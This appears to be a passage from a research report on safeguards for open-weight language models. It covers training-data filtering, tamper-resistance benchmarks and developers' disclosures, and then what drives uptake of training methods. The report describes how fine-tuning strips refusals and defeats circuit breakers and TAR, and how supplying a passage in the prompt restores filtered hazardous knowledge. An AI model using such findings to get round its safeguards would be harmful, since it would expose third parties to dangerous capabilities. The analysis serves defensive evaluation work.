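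| Filter | Biology, choices shown | Biology, choices hidden | MMLU (general knowledge) | Average of four general tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Blocklist only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Blocklist first, classifier added in the final phase | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Blocklist and classifier throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

The hidden-choice column is the better measure of knowledge because the answer choices can give away the correct answer. On the original WMDP-Bio questions, always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent. The team removed questions that other models could guess from the choices alone, but some clues may remain.

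Filtering does not clearly lower the general scores. The rise from 56.1 to 57.9 is not good evidence that filtering improves a model, because nearly all of it comes from LAMBADA, a test of guessing a passage's last word, and there is no obvious reason why removing biology text should help with that. Differences of a point or two in this table are probably noise, including the small loss under the strictest filter.

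The team then trained the models further on papers about the removed subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models protected by circuit breakers, with or without LAT. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' biology scores, but it soon disabled the circuit breakers.

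O'Brien and colleagues don't think 10,000 steps is a lot. Someone who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training material to be harder to get, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. But nobody has established how much material a tamperer would need.

The filtered models could still answer questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so a search tool could supply the missing knowledge. More filtering wouldn't fix this. Adding circuit breakers helped, but no combination of defenses held up when testers both trained the model further and supplied the passage. The team also taught models false biology but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

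Filtering may only suit certain kinds of harm. Other researchers had filtered out toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in only a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. This fits the results so far, but it is a hypothesis.

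There is some evidence that filtering becomes more effective as models get larger. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested filtering on medicine, removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. At 1.8 billion parameters, a filtered model needed 7,000 times as much compute as an unfiltered one to reach the same level in medicine, and the slowdown grew with model size. The largest current open models have hundreds of times as many parameters, so applying this trend to them is a large extrapolation.

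### Defences added after pretraining

Post-training defences have a much worse record. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that developers of these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of further training. When other researchers test the same defences, the best withstand only several hundred steps, and standard methods fail within dozens of steps. A step can cover one example or many, so these numbers are only roughly comparable.

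The same caution applies to *Deep Ignorance*. Its figure of 10,000 steps comes from the paper's own tests, while the figure of several hundred comes from outside teams. There is better reason to expect filtering to hold up, because the model never learned the filtered knowledge, but the gap could shrink when other teams try to break it.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the same tests on many of the post-training defences. They compared 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters under nine kinds of tampering and searched for the most damaging settings in each case. They scored answers to harmful requests with StrongREJECT, from 0 for a refusal or useless answer to 1 for full and convincing help. A result counted only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

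All 21 models had a worst-case harm score above 0.74. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that researchers had released with a built-in defence, and most of these did no better than the original.

| Version of Llama 3 8B Instruct | Worst-case harm after tampering | MMLU-Pro before tampering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No added defence | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| CRL, an extension of circuit breakers | 0.87 | 0.45 |
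| TAR | 0.76 | 0.18 |

TAR lowers the harm score, but it damages the model more than any developer would accept. The model's MMLU-Pro score drops 27 points to 0.18, which is not far above guessing on questions with up to ten choices. About 8 of those points come from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. This damage may account for some of TAR's apparent safety, because StrongREJECT gives lower harm scores to vague or unconvincing answers.

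Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, to three models. None resisted the full set of tests while keeping the model useful. Two, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 0.10 and still left the models at 0.70 or higher on average after deliberate tampering.

The defences do better against milder changes. When fine-tuning was limited to 64 steps and very little harmful data, a tuned version of a defence called Booster reduced the harm score of Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07. After harmless fine-tuning, the CRL version of Llama averaged 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the original. A developer might reasonably want this protection for customers who aren't trying to remove safeguards, even though it won't stop someone determined to do so.

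*TamperBench* doesn't settle whether filtering beats these methods in general. It didn't test filtered models, and it mainly measures whether a model complies, while *Deep Ignorance* measured what a model knows.

### What developers state

Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems in five areas and checked how often developers report working on each area. For each of ten leading organisations, they read the report or model card for the 2025 model family with the most downloads as of October 2025.

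| Area | Open problems | One of the questions | Reports that mention the area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | 3 | Does filtering work when harmful and useful skills overlap, as in hacking? | 6 of 10 |
| Unlearning and tamper-resistant training | 3 | Can a model resist using harmful information that it looks up? | 0 of 10 |
| Tests after tampering | 4 | Which changes to a model best represent the worst case? | 1 of 10 |
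| Staged release | 3 | Can a developer keep part of a model on its own servers without leaking it? | 0 of 10 |
| Tracing models | 3 | Can a watermark in the weights survive fine-tuning and compression? | 0 of 10 |

The six reports in the first row cover Qwen3, Gemma 3, gpt-oss, Nemotron Nano, Granite 3.3 and Phi-4. Fewer than six describe pretraining filters, because some describe safety data for later stages of training instead. The reports on DeepSeek-R1, EXAONE Deep, LLaDA and GLM-4.5 mention no safety curation.

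The ten reports don't mention tamper-resistant training, so its use could strictly be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. Tests of the weights narrow that range. OpenAI cut gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe prompts to nearly zero by training it further, with little loss of ability, and Qwen3 resisted tampering no better than other models in *TamperBench*. If either developer used such a defence without reporting it, the defence didn't work in these tests.

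The table below covers Llama, which isn't in the sample, and Inkling, which came out later. It also includes the two general-purpose models in the sample that best illustrate the difference between reporting that a filter was used and testing it.

| Model | Pretraining filter for safety | Described | Effect tested | Tests after further training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss (2025) | Stated | Partly | Yes, in part | Yes |
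| Gemma 3 (2025) | Stated | No | Not stated | Not stated |
| Llama | To confirm | No details public | To confirm | To confirm |
| Inkling (2026) | Possible, not clearly stated | No | Not stated | Yes |
| *Deep Ignorance* models (2025) | Stated | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row is a set of research checkpoints with a tested filter. Anyone can download them, but they shouldn't count as released models because they have no instruction training, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped training them when they were still much less capable than other models their size. The defended Llama checkpoints in *TamperBench* are also research models, so neither set shows that a developer trusted the method in a product.

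Among general-purpose models, OpenAI's gpt-oss comes closest to having a training-data filter that is both disclosed and tested. OpenAI says in the model card that it removed certain chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear data. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) add in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI reused its GPT-4o filter and cut several biology datasets by about half.

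To see whether cutting biology data from gpt-oss's training mattered, they compared the model with OpenAI's closed o4-mini, which performs about as well on general tests but didn't have its biology data cut in the same way. They removed o4-mini's refusals to make the comparison fair. gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so they concluded that the cut had no substantial effect.

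This is mainly a test of halving the data, though Casper and colleagues cite it as a case of filtering that didn't work. Wallace and colleagues don't say whether o4-mini also had the GPT-4o filter. If it did, the comparison couldn't measure that filter's effect. Halving is much weaker than what O'Brien and colleagues did, since a fact that appears in many documents will usually survive the loss of half of them. The result is therefore good evidence against light filtering but weak evidence against the thorough kind.

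Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) mentions "considerable safety filtering" of the model's pretraining data but does not describe the method. Google intended the filtering to make the model less likely to produce harmful content, and the policies listed beside it cover subjects such as hate speech, sexual content and bad medical advice. Producing such content depends more on a model's tendencies than on precise knowledge, so even a good filter of this kind might add little tamper resistance. The same passage confirms the earlier safety methods table's entry of SFT and RLHF for Gemma 3.

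The evidence for Llama is second-hand. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* lists Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among developers that have reported looking into filtering. That doesn't show that Meta used it, so Llama stays "to confirm" until someone finds the relevant passage in Meta's own documents.

Inkling is a 975-billion-parameter model from Thinking Machines. The company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) says that its data processing "may include" filtering for quality, safety or other objectives. This wording doesn't establish whether Inkling's training data was filtered, or how thoroughly. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) calls the use of data curation or post-training to reduce dangerous knowledge an active research question.

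Thinking Machines put more effort into finding out what a tamperer could do with Inkling, and fine-tuned versions of the model to estimate the worst case. It also ran its own tests on dangerous subjects and general misuse, in text, images and audio. Four outside organisations tested the model before release, including FAR.AI, which covered weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research, which covered deception and sabotage. Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models, and it advises users to add a guard model such as Llama Guard.

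So far, tests for tampering have spread further than defences against it. OpenAI's was the only such test in the sample from 2025, and Thinking Machines has since reported another. Developers have also begun to stage releases, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. None of gpt-oss, Gemma 3 or Inkling comes with a statement that its developer used RMU, circuit breakers or TAR.

### Why uptake may be low

The test results in *TamperBench* are enough to explain why a developer would not add post-training defences, which fail against a determined tamperer and may damage the model. Thinking Machines evidently doesn't consider these methods ready. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers outside researchers up to $50,000 in computing credits for work on open-weight safety, and the suggested topics include tamper-resistant training and classifiers for hazardous data.

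Filtering is harder to explain, because the published results are good and the filter takes little compute. The main expense comes from mistakes. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long training run and then have to start again. In *Deep Ignorance*, a full training run took about 120 times as much compute as the filter. A company that builds on someone else's base model would have to pay for all of pretraining to use the method.

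Developers also need to filter training data generated by other models, because text from a model trained on a subject could reintroduce what they filtered out of web pages. Thinking Machines trained Inkling partly on data generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

The objection that filtering removes useful abilities is stronger in some fields than in others. Filtering barely changed the general scores in *Deep Ignorance*, but the strict filter dropped 8.4 percent of pretraining documents, many of them harmless. A company selling a model to biologists would need to test it on biology work, which multiple-choice questions don't measure. The objection is even stronger for hacking, because no one has shown that filtering can remove what attackers need without also removing what defenders need, and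 few developers would give up security skills in a model they sell for coding.

Customers may not be asking for these safeguards. Axios reports that Thinking Machines is betting that companies care most about a model they can make their own, which gives the company little reason to make its weights harder to change. However, one company's sales pitch is weak evidence of overall demand, and filtering training data need not interfere with ordinary fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues also describe private incentives to develop these safeguards as limited, but they don't measure those incentives.

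The way developers judge releases may weaken the incentive to filter further. Both OpenAI and Thinking Machines gave weight to how much risk a release adds beyond that of the open models already available. A model trained on unfiltered data can pass that test as long as its competitors are unfiltered too, so the first developer to filter thoroughly takes on the burden and gets little credit.

Finally, uptake may look low partly because developers disclose little. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers who mention safety filtering say precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* and the UK AI Security Institute make the same complaint, but EleutherAI and the Institute were partners in that project, so the three sources reflect one group's view.

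Filtering takes few resources, so a large developer could easily do it without mentioning it. Silence therefore doesn't prove that developers don't filter. The possibility of undisclosed filtering does less to ease the worry about tampering, because a developer can reduce hazardous data and see no measurable effect, as happened with gpt-oss.

Outsiders can look for an unreported filter the way OpenAI checked its own. They can test many models on general knowledge and on a hazardous subject, then look for one that does much worse on the hazardous subject than its general score predicts. The strictly filtered model in *Deep Ignorance* would stand out, since it scored 24 percent on the hidden-choice biology test, against 36 percent for its unfiltered counterpart, with nearly the same MMLU score. Testers have to eliminate refusals first, because a refusal can be mistaken for a lack of knowledge.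 A gap would still not prove that the developer filtered on purpose, since the training data might have contained little biology to begin with.

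## What predicts whether a method is taken up

Developers rarely report thorough data filtering despite its good published results, so uptake must depend on more than merit. It probably also depends on evidence from large models, how big a change the method requires, whether it fits existing training code, whether its code is released, where its authors work, and whether it brings commercial benefit. The best data on most of these factors come from reinforcement learning, where Pan compared methods that training frameworks included with methods they left out.

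### Included methods against the rest

Pan took the 31 general methods from 2025 that at least one of the seven frameworks had included, and drew 150 others at random from the same quarters. The coders read the first version of each paper without knowing which group it belonged to.

| Feature of the paper | Included | Others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained a model of at least 30 billion parameters | 41% | 10% |
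| Changed a coefficient, clip, mask or weight in the existing loss | 29% | 9% |
| Added a training stage or another model | 26% | 53% |
| Had at least one industry author | 90% | 64% |
| Came from a company that maintains one of the frameworks | 32% | 15% |
| Set out to fix an observed training failure | 84% | 70% |
| Tested in more than one domain | 55% | 48% |
| Linked its training code | 44% | 44% |
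| Reported the computing used | 19% | 29% |

Pan singles out the first two rows. ByteDance maintains verl and NVIDIA maintains NeMo-RL, and each company may favour its own work in its framework, so Pan repeated the comparison on narrower sets of papers.

| Papers compared | Large model: included, others | p | Coefficient change: included, others | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 12 of 29, 14 of 141 | <0.001 | 9 of 31, 13 of 149 | 0.004 |
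| Only those with an industry author | 10 of 25, 11 of 90 | 0.003 | 7 of 26, 9 of 93 | 0.045 |
| Without methods included by their own company's framework | 9 of 24, 14 of 141 | 0.001 | 8 of 26, 13 of 149 | 0.004 |
| Without any paper from a framework company | 6 of 19, 9 of 119 | 0.007 | 6 of 21, 13 of 128 | 0.031 |

Both gaps remain when every paper from a framework company is excluded, so favouritism can't be the main explanation. The evidence is stronger for the size gap than for the coefficient gap. Because Pan coded about a dozen features, a Bonferroni correction would require p below about 0.004. In the full comparison, the p-value for the size gap is below that threshold and the p-value for the coefficient gap is about equal to it. Neither is below it in the last row, where few included papers remain.

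Pan chose those two features by the ratio between the groups, which understates the difference in industry authorship. Because 64 percent of the other papers had an industry author, the rate among included papers couldn't be twice as high. The difference is clearer in the share of papers with no industry author, which was 36 percent for the other papers and 10 percent for the included ones.

### From shares to chances

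"41 percent against 10 percent" doesn't mean that a paper with a large model has a 41 percent chance of inclusion. To get that chance, start from how rare inclusion is:

1. Of 769 general methods from 2025, frameworks included 31 and left out 738.
2. If 41 percent of the 31 trained a large model, that is about 13 papers.
3. If 10 percent of the 738 did, that is about 74 papers.
4. Of those 87 papers, frameworks included 13, or about 15 percent.

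The same steps work for the other features.

| Feature | Chance of inclusion with it | Chance without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model of at least 30 billion parameters | 15% | 3% |
| Coefficient change | 12% | 3% |
| Industry author | 6% | 1% |
| Linked training code | 4% | 4% |

Even with a large model, about six papers in seven don't get in. And the 15 percent depends on several assumptions.

This figure is based on the assumption that papers that don't state a model size are similar to those that do. If the unstated sizes all narrow the gap, the figure falls to about 10 percent. The samples are also small, so sampling error alone could put the figure anywhere from about 8 to 25 percent.

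The calculation also assumes that the 150 papers represent all 738. Pan chose the 150 to match how the included papers were distributed across quarters, so the first quarter of 2025 supplied 21 percent of them but only 9 percent of the year's methods. If large models became more common during the year, the true chance is lower than 15 percent.

Frameworks are also less likely to include a method from a new paper than one from 2025. They included only 1.3 percent of the methods from the first quarter of 2026 within 180 days. With that base rate and the same shares, a method from a paper with a large model has about a 5 percent chance of being included within 180 days.

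If model size and coefficient changes are independent, a paper with both has a 37 percent chance of having its method taken up. But Pan doesn't report how often the two occur together, so that figure could be badly wrong. These numbers also don't show what would happen if researchers repeated a given paper's experiments on a larger model.

### Whether frameworks select for real gains

Pan doesn't measure how much each method helps. Unsuccessful proposals included training results about as often as successful ones, which shows only that including results doesn't predict success.

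Whether a method improved results mattered in at least one case. In June 2025, a NeMo-RL developer implemented a correction to the gradient of the KL penalty, then withdrew it because experiments showed no improvement. The correction was added a year later as part of a bug fix, because the code was incorrect without it, and every NeMo-RL run with a KL penalty now uses it.

Retests of published methods give adopters good reason to distrust reported gains. None of the DPO variants that Li tested significantly beat the original. Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt more than 40 changes to the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, in one code base and found that most didn't help (*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, 2021). Most of those that did help were minor, made the model larger or slower, or came from the code base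 used for the tests.

*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 newer modifications on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Six beat the unmodified model across 12 benchmarks, seven were within the noise and six were worse. Only two of the improvements, Softpick and HybridNorm, remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. At 3 billion parameters, training with HybridNorm collapsed on all three random seeds.

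Even two may be too many, because the estimate of noise comes from only three runs of the unmodified model. When Zhao and colleagues compared three Softpick runs with those three, the p-value was 0.0053, above the corrected threshold of 0.0026. On the other hand, they didn't tune settings for each change, so some changes may have failed for lack of tuning.

Architecture is only an analogy for post-training, but these results affect how to read Pan's two main gaps. HybridNorm's collapse suggests that adopters can learn something from a test on a large model that they can't learn from a small test. If minor changes are more likely to help, as Narang and colleagues found, frameworks may include more of them because they work, and ease of adding them may matter less than it seems.

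### Small changes, fit and released code

A coefficient change is small for users, who usually see only one or two settings, but it takes about as much code as a new loss term. The pull requests that added such methods changed a median of 88 lines, compared with 80 for new loss terms and 141 for new stages or models.

Fit with the existing code seems to matter more than length. Frameworks included ten of 187 methods that change clipping, off-policy correction or how the loss adds up tokens. These methods modify a calculation that every run already performs. Frameworks included only four of 554 methods that change how the model samples its answers or how training assigns credit to parts of an answer. Part of that difference comes from measuring uptake by inclusion in frameworks, because users can change sampling in their own code without a framework option.

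Released code makes no visible difference to uptake. The two percentages are identical, but with so few included papers, the true difference could be nearly 20 points in either direction. Code release was also one of the two fields on which Pan's readers disagreed most when they coded the same papers twice. The field records only whether the first version of a paper linked to code, not whether the code ran.

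That distinction mattered in *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which tested the code of 31 safety benchmarks. Only 39 percent of the benchmarks had code that worked without changes. Their papers drew more citations per day than papers with no accessible code (p = 0.005), while papers whose code needed repairs did not. The two studies can both be right, because people use a benchmark by running its released code, whereas a framework's contributors can write a new clipping rule from the formula. But citations measure attention, so the benchmark result is only indirect evidence about use.

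### Employers, reputation and commercial benefit

Industry authors could help a method get taken up because they may have more computing power, know which failures occur in real training runs, or know the people who maintain the frameworks. Delta learning reached Olmo 3 through researchers who worked on both, and an author's affiliation doesn't show personal ties of that kind.

Chu and colleagues found no link between industry involvement and a benchmark's citations (p = 0.83), but citations per day correlated strongly (0.71) with author reputation, measured by the highest h-index among a paper's authors. (An h-index of 40 means that a researcher has 40 papers with at least 40 citations each.) Chu and colleagues point out that prominent researchers may do better work, and the study's data can't separate this effect from readers' preference for famous authors.

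It is reasonable for a maintainer to consider who developed a method. Several hundred new methods appear each quarter, most reported gains may not hold up, and checking one properly takes days of computing. A well-known team with a large training run is a quick sign that a method is worth a look. Relying on that sign can still be unfair to unknown authors whose methods are just as good.

Nobody has directly measured the commercial benefit of these methods. Most of the widely included ones address failures that appear in long or large training runs, where a collapse wastes a lot of money. This is consistent with commercial benefit driving uptake, but the pattern would look the same if maintainers ignored money and fixed the failures they encountered.

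### Separating the explanations

Large computing budgets, skilled engineers, company ties and reputation tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which of them affects whether a method is taken up.

Inclusion rates could be almost the same as those in the table above even if model size had no effect. Suppose that 100 of 769 papers come from prominent teams, and that frameworks include 18 percent of those and 2 percent of the other 669, whatever size of model they train. Suppose also that 75 of the prominent teams' papers train a large model and only ten of the others do. Frameworks would then include 16 percent of the papers with large models and 3 percent of the rest.

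Pan's checks wouldn't detect this, because a team can be prominent without having a company author. The example is extreme, since it requires three quarters of prominent teams' papers to use large models. Reputation therefore probably explains only part of the gap.

Methods from the same paper share authors, computing resources and reputation, so comparing their uptake partly controls for those factors. All seven frameworks offer GSPO, but only slime offers the second method Pan lists from the GSPO paper, a way of replaying expert choices that GSPO makes unnecessary. Two more methods in Pan's catalogue come from DeepSeek's V3.2 report. Only TRL and slime offer one, and only TRL offers the other, although both methods come from one of the best-known developers and a model with 671 billion parameters. Reputation and scale therefore aren't enough to get a method widely adopted, and adopters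 seem to judge the method itself.

A better study would measure the gain independently:

1. Take the included methods and match each one with two or three others from the same quarter that change the same part of training.
2. Implement all of them in one code base, with equal tuning, several random seeds and two model sizes. Run the baseline many times to measure the noise.
3. Record each team's earlier citations, computing, company ties and largest model.
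4. Test whether the measured gain predicts inclusion among teams of similar reputation, and whether reputation predicts inclusion among methods with similar gains.

With only 37 included methods, such a study could examine three or four predictors at once before the estimates became unreliable. Researchers could also track papers that add a large-model result in a later version. The team and the method stay the same, so a rise in proposals or inclusions after the new version would be better evidence that scale matters.

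Researchers could test the effect of reputation more directly by showing maintainers descriptions of methods, with the authors' names and the model size assigned at random, and asking which ones they would accept. A simple comparison needs about 80 independent judgements per version to detect a difference between 60 and 80 percent acceptance. Maintainers should agree to this beforehand and judge descriptions rather than fake pull requests, which would waste their time. Their answers may not match what they would do in practice.

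### Comparison with Rogers's five attributes

The best-known theory of how new ideas spread, developed by the sociologist Everett Rogers, holds that adoption depends on how people perceive five attributes of an innovation. *Exploring Perceptions of Colorectal Cancer and Fecal Immunochemical Testing Among African Americans*, a public health study, defines these attributes and cites a finding that they explain 49 to 87 percent of the variation in adoption rates.

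| Attribute | Meaning | Closest evidence in Pan's data | Fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relative advantage | Seems better than what it replaces | No measure of gain | Untested |
| Compatibility | Suits existing needs and practice | Changes to existing loss calculations do better than changes to sampling | Good |
| Complexity | Seems difficult to use | Methods that add a stage or a model do worse | Good |
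| Trialability | Users can try it before adopting it | Released code makes no visible difference | Poor |
| Observability | Others can see the results | Large-model results and named failures are more common | Possible |

In a review of 75 articles, Tornatzky and Klein (1982) found that compatibility, relative advantage and complexity had the most consistent links to adoption. Pan's data support the links for compatibility and complexity, although most of the evidence for both comes from the same few features.

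The poor fit on trialability may come from measuring it by whether code was released. Most users only start trying a method once a framework includes it, because they can then turn it on with one setting. Trialability would therefore predict use after inclusion better than inclusion itself.

The theory also covers reputation. *Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers, 1983) discusses status under relative advantage, and argues that people often rely on the opinions of others like themselves when they judge a new idea. But the theory is hard to test, because a large training run could count as relative advantage, observability or status, and almost any result can be made to fit afterwards. A fair test would assign each feature to an attribute before looking at which methods were taken up. Because the attributes are so flexible, the 49 to 87 percent figure shouldn't be applied to training methods.

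Some researchers doubt that such predictors can carry over between cases. *Introduction of shared electronic records*, a study of health service computing, argues that complex innovations are inherently unpredictable and that the search for reproducible effect sizes will probably fail. This objection is weak for a one-line change to a loss, which works much the same way in every framework, but stronger for a change that reorganises a developer's whole training process. For that kind of change, a detailed case history may be more useful than a table of percentages.

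### Whether the pattern holds for safety methods

Most of Pan's methods benefit whoever adopts them. If a training run collapses, the developer sees the problem at once and loses the compute spent on it. A tamper-resistant model mainly benefits people who will never use it, and the developer can't show that it prevented an attack.

Rogers (2002), in *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, explains that innovations spread rather slowly when they require action now to avoid an unwanted event later, partly because the reward is delayed. Rogers was writing about preventing addiction, where the adopter may eventually benefit, but a developer that filters hazardous biology out of its data may never benefit.

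Filtering is also hard to try out, because a developer sees its effect on a large model only after pretraining one. *Recognizing the preventive quality in the adoption of innovations* reviews evidence that solar panels are adopted faster because an owner can try them at one site before installing them at others.

There are some signs that developers are more likely to take up methods that protect their paying customers than methods that protect other people. OpenAI and NVIDIA both trained models to resist instructions that would hijack them, which protects customers. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 resisted hidden instructions but never refused to build an exploit, a refusal that would protect other people. Tamper-resistant training also mainly protects other people, and none of the ten reports that Casper and colleagues read mentions it.

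Refusal training is the main counterexample. It too mostly protects people other than the developer, yet most developers' models refuse openly malicious requests. Harm to others can also hurt the developer through bad publicity, regulation and business customers' rules, so a method can be taken up without benefiting the developer directly.

The predictors from reinforcement learning also predict low uptake of tamper resistance. *Deep Ignorance* and *TamperBench* tested only small models, so neither provides evidence at the scale that distinguishes the methods Pan included. Lambert argues that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly becoming less accessible because of the resources it needs, which will make such evidence harder for academic teams to produce. The methods may also not be ready, since the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* judges technical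 risk mitigation for open-weight models to be immature overall. Because each of these reasons could explain low uptake on its own, a low count can't show that the cause is a lack of private benefit.

A more useful comparison would hold the other predictors constant. For example, a developer could add a reward for ignoring hidden instructions or a reward for refusing to build exploits to the same reinforcement learning stage. Both need similar code, compute and evidence, but the first mainly protects customers and the second mainly protects third parties. If developers of otherwise similar models report the first much more often, that would be better evidence that private benefit drives the uptake of safety methods.

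## Using uptake evidence to choose research

A low chance of uptake counts against a project only if the project's value depends on a developer using the method. Research can also change what other researchers try, show users what a model does, or put pressure on its developer. Before looking at adoption figures, a funder should ask how valuable the project would be if no developer ever used the result.

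| Source of value | Example | Who has to act | Evidence to look for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use by a developer | Clip-higher | A team training a model | Inclusion in frameworks, stated use |
| Knowledge | The account of why GRPO lengthens wrong answers | Other researchers | Later work that changes course |
| Measurement | *TamperBench* | Evaluators and customers | Tests of current models |
| Public pressure | The check of ten developers' reports for safety measures | Regulators, buyers, journalists | New disclosures or changed practice |

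Many projects offer both a technique for developers to adopt and new knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* offered a data filter, and it also showed that a filtered model can still use hazardous facts in its prompt, which is worth knowing even if nobody adopts the filter. But nearly any applicant can promise knowledge, so it helps to ask who would act differently because of the result.

A measurement project also has to keep up with new models. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) studied academic papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine and law. The median paper tested models about 10 points below the best public model of the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. However, they had to infer most of the test dates, and the gap was only 3.5 points among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, so the size of the lag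 is uncertain.

### Aiming for adoption

One view is that researchers should work on problems whose solutions people use. Pan counted how many general reinforcement learning methods have abstracts that name a given training failure, and how many of those methods reached a framework.

| Failure named in the abstract | Methods | Included | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instability in mixture-of-experts models | 6 | 4 | 67% |
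| Extreme importance ratios | 18 | 5 | 28% |
| Cost of a value model | 31 | 6 | 19% |
| Mismatch between generation and training | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| Entropy collapse | 87 | 4 | 5% |
| Drift in answer length | 167 | 5 | 3% |
| Sparse reward | 218 | 4 | 2% |
| Loss of diversity | 156 | 2 | 1% |

A researcher who wants to see a method used should think hard before adding to the 218 papers on sparse reward. Switching to a topic in the top rows may not help, though, because those rows contain few papers, and it is mostly teams training large mixture-of-experts models that run into expert instability. A researcher who picks that topic doesn't gain those teams' computing resources or contacts.

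Pan also suggests some practical steps. Authors can open a public issue that names the failure, the change and the evidence. Of the 94 additions that came through a pull request, 22 followed an earlier request in the same repository. Authors can also say which configuration field their method changes, and supply a configuration, a random seed and a short run on a public model so that a maintainer can check the code with little effort. NeMo-RL's reviewers asked for training results in eight of 13 successful pull requests. A team with little computing power can pick a failure reported in large runs and publish a measurement that reveals it, so that a group with more can test the fix. Pan doesn't show that any of these steps raises the chance of inclusion, but most of them take little time.

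Developers tend to fix the problems that hurt them, which weakens this view. The LongCat team used its own method to replace prompts that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. The developers of Ling and Ring 2.6 replaced the fixed limits in masked importance sampling with a test based on KL divergence. An academic method for either problem might have been added to several frameworks while changing little about how large developers train their models.

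### Why low uptake can mislead

Most research attempts fail. If a funder backs 50 independent projects, each with a 2 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64 percent. One method with uptake like DPO's would be an excellent return, even if the other 49 went unused. Uptake can also come late: NeMo-RL added a correction to its KL penalty a year after a developer had tried the correction and withdrawn it.

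A more serious objection to using uptake as a guide is that developers choose methods for capability and stability. They may not use a method that mainly protects other people, however good it is, so a funder who follows uptake will copy the developers' priorities.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on those priorities. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities. They classed 1,178 of these as work on safety and reliability, with help from a language model. They also searched titles and abstracts for subjects where deployed systems could do harm. The counts below divide credit for each paper among institutions according to their share of its authors.

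| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Company papers per 100 university papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 | 43 |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 28 | 24 | 86 |
| Behaviour, including persuasion and sycophancy | 16 | 6 | 38 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 17 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 |

Companies published relatively often on accuracy, which their customers notice, and rarely on misinformation, which mostly harms other people. This is weak evidence for the objection. Universities neglected high-stakes subjects as a whole nearly as much, giving them 6 percent of their papers compared with 4 percent at companies. Companies also gave a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability than universities did, 16 percent compared with 12 percent. The sample includes no Chinese developer, and a company can study a risk without publishing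 its work.

Other gaps have less to do with who gets hurt. Lambert (2026), in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*, lists six subjects that he considers vastly underexplored:

- the software that manages what a model sees as it works
- character training, which shapes a model's personality
- open environments for reinforcement learning
- control over how much a model reasons
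- scaling laws for reinforcement learning
- scaling laws for systems of several models

Character training is the best fit for a safety funder, since Lambert ties it to safety and trust. Scaling laws for reinforcement learning are a weaker fit, because large developers need them to plan expensive training runs and may already have worked them out without publishing them.

Neglected work on open-weight models includes several open problems that Casper and colleagues list, such as testing models after tampering and tracing modified copies.

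A funder who disregards uptake can justify backing any unused method, including a useless one. TAR's absence from released models is unsurprising, for example, because the defence cuts a model's MMLU-Pro score by more than half. A funder who backs neglected work should therefore ask for evidence that doesn't depend on developers' interest, such as an outside team's attack on the method, and should agree in advance on the result that would end the funding.

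### Repairing the channel

Funders could instead spend their money on what lies between papers and models, which includes data, computing, maintainers' time and disclosure.

Data may be the hardest to supply. Hall (2026) argues in *There is no posttraining data commons* that pretraining could draw on decades of public text, while post-training needs tasks, which people rarely record in a form that a model can attempt repeatedly. A reinforcement learning task needs a starting environment that software can restore exactly, a statement of what the user wants, a set of tools and a grader.

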